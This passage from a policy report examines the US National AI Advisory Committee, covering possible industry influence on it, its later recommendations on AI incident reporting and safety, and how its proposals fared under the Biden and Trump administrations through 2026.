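Twelve of the 26 members worked for companies: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, IBM, Salesforce, Workday, SAS, DataRobot, Anthropic, Credo AI and Vera. Espinel's trade association represented software companies. The other 13 came from universities, nonprofits and a union federation. Vogel said at Brookings that members served as individuals, but a Google executive still has an interest in Google's business while advising the government.

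Federal ethics law barred NAIAC's members from taking part in a federal matter in which they, a spouse, a minor child or their employer had a financial interest. The rule covered broad policies as well as decisions about a particular company. A member with such an interest had to stay out of both the discussion and the vote, unless an exception applied or the member received a waiver. Another rule covered matters involving, among others, anyone the member had worked for within the past year.

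The National AI Research Resource was an obvious place to check for a conflict of interest for Manyika, because the government might pay cloud companies such as Google to supply it. NAIAC sets out the conflict rules in its first-year report but does not name anyone who stepped aside or received a waiver. Members may have had no disqualifying interests, relied on exceptions, or withdrawn from some discussions without the report mentioning it. The May 2024 agenda lists a presentation called "Ethics guidance to inform conflict decision" just before the committee considered its draft recommendations. The presentation was probably about conflicts of interest, so members had apparently received advice on when to withdraw by then.

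The report's reliance on the voluntary AI RMF is the best evidence of industry influence. Most companies would prefer voluntary guidance to a licensing system, and Espinel argued in her own statement for wider use of the framework. She also chaired the trustworthy AI group, which covered that subject. But only four of the group's eleven regular members worked for companies, and six came from universities or nonprofits. The group had other reasons to choose the framework, which was new, ready to use and popular with civil rights organizations as well as businesses.

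Five of the research group's nine regular members worked for companies, including Amazon's vice president for data and machine learning, and a Microsoft executive was co-chair. Yet the committee's warning about centralized industry power and its call for "a true alternative to our current AI landscape" both appear in the part on research. If the company employees had been protecting their employers' dominance, they could easily have weakened this passage.

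A less flattering explanation is that spreading the computing contracts among several suppliers could suit Google, Amazon and Microsoft, because each would avoid the risk of losing all the work to a rival. The warning is still evidence against a simple story of industry control, but weaker than it first appears.

The companies also had different interests. Credo AI and Vera sell products for managing AI risks, so they could gain customers if federal contractors had to adopt the AI RMF. O'Sullivan, Vera's chief executive, signed the statement in favor of the most regulation. Microsoft had an executive on the committee, but the report cites a Justice Department settlement with Microsoft as an example of enforcing anti-discrimination law.

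The text does not support the claim that companies dictated the report, but it can't rule out less visible influence, because a proposal that failed in a working group would not appear in the final version. The groups' early drafts would be better evidence on this than the published report.

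## Later advice and what the government did

### Shorter papers and more meetings

In its second year, the committee began giving its advice in papers on single subjects, such as AI literacy or how agencies buy AI, instead of in one long report. Members had held four public meetings by the time they released their first draft in April 2023. NAIAC lists another 18 from June 2023 to September 2024, some spread over several days, at which members voted on the papers. NIST's archive has 19 sets of recommendations from this period, along with findings, statements and explanatory guides.

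The committee also reorganized its working groups. By April 2024 it had five new ones, covering the future of AI and competitiveness; work; education and awareness; international collaboration; and safety, trust and rights. Manyika is not listed in any of them, although he had belonged to all five original groups ex officio. Vogel is not listed either, so the lists probably leave out the chair and vice chair.

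Most of the public sessions were briefings by outside experts. In August 2023, members heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for their warnings about advanced AI. In February 2024, Jeff Dean of Google spoke about AI in science. Manyika also worked at Google, but that is not evidence that he invited Dean, and NAIAC does not record who did.

Short papers let the committee respond to events within weeks. In October 2023, amid public argument about whether AI could threaten humanity's survival, members issued a statement that such arguments "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks". They added that the debate should not draw attention away from AI's benefits either. They took no position on how likely a catastrophe was. Having 19 separate papers, however, would have made it hard for a President to tell which proposals mattered most to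 the committee.

### Reporting harm from AI

In November 2023 the committee recommended that the government try out a system for reporting "adverse events", meaning harm that an AI system causes after release. Developers, organizations that use AI and members of the public would be able to file reports. Members argued that regulators could do little about the risks of advanced models while those risks were so poorly understood.

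Medicine has worked this way for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects to the Food and Drug Administration, which looks for patterns the original trials missed. Suppose three hospitals use the same transcription software, and each notices that it occasionally adds a dose that no one mentioned. Each hospital might treat the error as a local fault, but a central record would show that all three had the same problem.

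Such a system can show that a kind of harm happens but not how often, because nobody counts the uses that went well. It also depends on people being willing to report, and a company may prefer to keep its failures quiet. The committee's summary of the proposal includes no requirement to report.

A month earlier, members had proposed a rapid response team from several agencies to monitor AI risks and work with companies and universities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends a stronger federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026). This recommendation is closer to the response team than to a public reporting system, but the resemblance doesn't show that the plan's drafters took the idea from NAIAC.

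Manyika was still vice chair in November 2023. The committee's summary credits the reporting proposal to no individual member.

### What counts as AI safety

In March 2024 the committee heard from 15 experts on AI safety, and in May it published its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024). The committee's main conclusion was that safety depends on how people use a system as well as on the system itself. A self-driving car that fails to recognize pedestrians with darker skin has a technical fault, but a language model that writes a convincing email for a fraudster may be working as designed.

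Members therefore wanted "AI safety" to cover everything from discrimination by simple decision software to help with chemical or biological weapons. They found that existing tests did not cover this range, as 86% of evaluations of generative AI measured only what a system could do, not how people interacted with it or how it affected society. They also cited an estimate that safety made up only 2% of AI research. They described the evidence for catastrophic risks, as it stood in early 2024, as "for now, largely speculative".

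The committee recommended that NIST's new AI Safety Institute take this broad view of its subject and that the government pay for much more research on testing. The two recommendations depended on each other because the institute's budget was only about $10 million, which might have been too little to cover every kind of harm well.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks include testing AI for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assessing foreign systems, and making voluntary agreements with companies. The listed tasks are much narrower than what NAIAC had asked for, since they don't include discrimination or other everyday harms.

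Manyika was vice chair when the committee approved the safety paper, but he is not one of its six named contributors, who were Paula Goldman, Janet Haven, Daniel Ho, Ashley Llorens, Christina Montgomery and Liz O'Sullivan. A quorum approved the text, and the paper does not list individual votes.

### Ten priorities for President Trump

Members began discussing advice for the next administration in late 2024. On 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump's inauguration, they voted for a draft with ten priorities.

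| Subject | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Workforce | A national summit on AI and prosperity; simpler training and benefits for displaced workers |
| Awareness | A national campaign to teach the basics of AI |
| Education | A version of the AI RMF for schools; events to develop teaching tools |
| Science | A funding strategy covering all the research agencies |
| Health | Wider use of linked health records for research; lower administrative costs |
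| Government | A fully staffed NAIIO; a shared way for agencies to test AI models |
| Small organizations | A task force led by the Small Business Administration |
| Governance | More money for the AI Safety Institute; closer agreement with other countries |
| AI for the American people | A list of public goals for AI, with one ambitious project to start |
| Law enforcement | A White House task force on scams, stalking and other crimes that use AI |

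The members tried to make the advice appeal to Trump, and footnotes tied many of the proposals to orders from his first term. NAIAC (2025) incorrectly states that Trump signed the 2020 act into law in December 2019. He vetoed the defense bill that contained it, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021.

In the draft, members also repeated their 2023 recommendations for a fully staffed NAIIO, a task force for small organizations and a multilateral research institute. This suggests that those recommendations had not been carried out under Biden.

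The committee wanted Trump to announce the goals for public-interest AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, but this proposal was out of date before it reached the White House. As of March, the final version still had to go to NIST and the Commerce Secretary first, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI advisory committee has voted to finalize transition recommendations* (2025).

Manyika's term as vice chair was due to run until April 2025, so he presumably still held the post at the time of the vote. There is no record of his personal role. Vogel is the only member named in NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligance Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2025), although the May 2024 agenda had listed both Vogel and Manyika for the opening and closing remarks. FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* quotes Vogel, Susan Gonzales and Trooper Sanders.

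The draft repeatedly cites *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN body Manyika co-chaired. This may reflect his influence, but it was a prominent report on a subject the committee had to cover, and the international working group had its own chairs, Victoria Espinel and Navrina Singh.

### Executive Order 14110 and the question of credit

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the first-year report. The order gave federal agencies dozens of tasks. It also required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests, going further than NAIAC had.

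Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the revoked order and to change or cancel anything that conflicted with the new policy. Some of that work remained in effect after the revocation, including guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which stayed in force until OMB replaced it.

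In its second-year report, the committee said that Biden's order and other measures had "fulfilled and operationalized many priorities" from the first report. To support this, it paired recommendations with government actions. The actions resemble the recommendations, but some only loosely. For example, the committee paired its proposal for a digital service academy, which would be a new university, with an instruction to identify where the government needed more AI staff. It also included the statement by the four dissenting members, which the committee as a whole had never adopted.

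In at least one case, the committee recommended something the government had already done. NIST launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In December the committee recommended setting up such an institute inside NIST, and it later noted that the White House had done so.

Many of the ideas were also older than NAIAC. The order sets up a trial of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task ...", a separate body. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had proposed a technology council led by the Vice President. Yll Bajraktari, who chaired NAIAC's competitiveness group, had been that commission's executive director, so this idea probably reached NAIAC through him.

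The passages that NAIAC quotes from the order do not credit the committee. NAIAC says that a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cited its work as a foundation, which is the closest thing to outside recognition. NAIAC may well have helped by showing that companies, academics and a union federation could agree on these proposals, but there is little evidence that any of the proposals would have failed without it.

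### AI officials in agencies

Of NAIAC's recommendations, the government most closely followed the one for a senior AI official in each agency. The committee had wanted an executive order requiring the position, followed by OMB guidance on the role. Biden's order called for Chief AI Officers, and OMB's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 gave agencies 60 days to name them. In the largest agencies, the officer had to hold executive rank, which addressed the committee's complaint that earlier AI duties had gone to junior staff.

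The officers had to promote AI and also manage its risks, so their job had the same conflict as NAIAC's proposal. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which required agencies to keep their Chief AI Officers or appoint new ones. The White House now described the officers mainly as advocates for AI. NAIAC's members had suggested something similar that January, when they wrote that these officials could help agencies that saw AI "purely from the risk perspective".

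The post therefore continued after the order that created it ended. Of the five recommendations traced here, this one is the most likely to still be in effect in late 2026.

### A council in the White House

NAIAC had suggested an Emerging Technology Council of cabinet secretaries and senior White House staff. Biden's order created a White House AI Council to coordinate policy across agencies. This council had a similar membership but dealt only with AI.

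The council lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. For most of the next two years, the Office of Science and Technology Policy had the leading role. It drew up the AI Action Plan and was responsible for overseeing the work that followed.

In October 2026 Trump created the "Super Intelligence Force". Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reported that its leaders are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force adopted a charter at its first meeting, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). It also set up a study of risks and several committees, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

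The White House has a coordinating body for AI again, but it is not much like NAIAC's council. The committee wanted civil rights, the economy and national security to have equal weight, and an intelligence chief is an unlikely choice to lead such a body. None of these reports connects the task force with NAIAC.

### Computing power for researchers

In its first-year report, the committee asked the White House to carry out the federal task force's plan for the National AI Research Resource, which was estimated to cost $2.6 billion over six years. As a first step under Biden's order, the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a trial in 2024. It gave researchers and teachers access to computing power and data, much of it contributed by companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

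The trial continued after January 2025. The AI Action Plan called for building on the trial's partnerships with companies and preparing a lasting version, and NSF then announced an operations center to run it. This is the clearest case of an idea that both parties supported.

The resource's permanent status depends on Congress. In 2024 the House Science Committee approved the CREATE AI Act, which would formally establish the resource. Members reintroduced the bill in 2025, but it had not become law by January 2026. At that point the government had a working program, but not the large, secure national supply that NAIAC had recommended.

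### The AI Risk Management Framework

NAIAC had asked for a trial of the AI RMF in a few agencies and adequate funding for NIST's work on AI. In its second-year report, the committee said the order called on a range of agencies to adopt the framework, which overstated what the order required. The order directed the Department of Homeland Security to work the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure and NIST to write a companion guide for generative AI, but it did not set up the trial.

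OMB's 2024 memorandum had more practical effect. Before using AI that could affect people's rights or safety, agencies had to test it and assess its likely impact. These requirements drew partly on the AI RMF but, unlike the framework, were mandatory. The Trump administration's 2025 memorandum kept a version of them for "high-impact" AI.

The AI RMF was still in place as voluntary guidance in January 2026, but the AI Action Plan had encouraged NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it. NAIAC's definition of trustworthy AI relied on the framework and included fairness, so such a revision could weaken part of what the committee wanted agencies to adopt.

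In January 2025, the committee was still asking for a "significant increase" in the AI Safety Institute's budget. Biden's order could give NIST new work, but only Congress could fund it.

### Immigration of skilled workers

The committee had recommended lower barriers for foreign technology workers. In his order, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to clarify and modernize the immigration routes for AI experts, including visas for people of extraordinary ability and a program for startup founders. The department updated its guidance and, in December 2024, its rules for the H-1B, the main skilled-work visa. The annual limits on H-1B visas and permanent residency did not change, because Congress sets them.

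Policy then moved in the opposite direction when Trump imposed a $100,000 payment in September 2025 on many new H-1B applications for workers outside the country. A large AI company could afford this for an engineer it badly wanted, but a university or startup often could not. The measure was due to expire after a year unless Trump extended it, so the status of this recommendation in late 2026 is less certain than that of the other four. Even without the payment, the caps and long waits that NAIAC mainly complained about would remain until Congress changed the law.

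### The committee in 2026

NAIAC still exists in law, but there is little sign that it is active. NIST wrote on the committee's page, updated on 22 July 2026, that no meetings were scheduled, though the charter calls for at least two a year.

It is unclear how many members remain. As of January 2025, the terms of all but four were due to end that April. Raimondo had appointed those four, Beth Cobert, Angie Cooper, Christopher Howard and Aneesh Chopra, in 2024 for terms lasting until September 2027. If the Commerce Secretary neither renewed nor replaced the members whose terms were due to end in April, the committee has at most four members, fewer than the minimum of nine in its charter.

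The Trump administration ended about 160 similar panels in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*, and left others with no members or meetings. NAIAC has more protection than most because Congress required the Commerce Secretary to establish it and exempted it from the usual rule that ends advisory committees after two years. Its current charter, which NIST filed in September 2024, lasts until September 2028 unless the government renews it or ends it sooner.

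A President therefore can't abolish the committee by executive order, and ending the charter early would leave the Commerce Secretary in conflict with the statute. But an administration can still make the committee ineffective by dismissing members, leaving seats empty, calling no meetings or ignoring its advice.

The administration could instead fill the committee with its own choices. NIST has invited nominations and said that members may have to advise on subjects in the AI Action Plan, which suggests that officials at least considered reviving it. Congress could also change the committee's duties or abolish it. In January 2026 the House Science Committee held a hearing to prepare for renewing the 2020 act.
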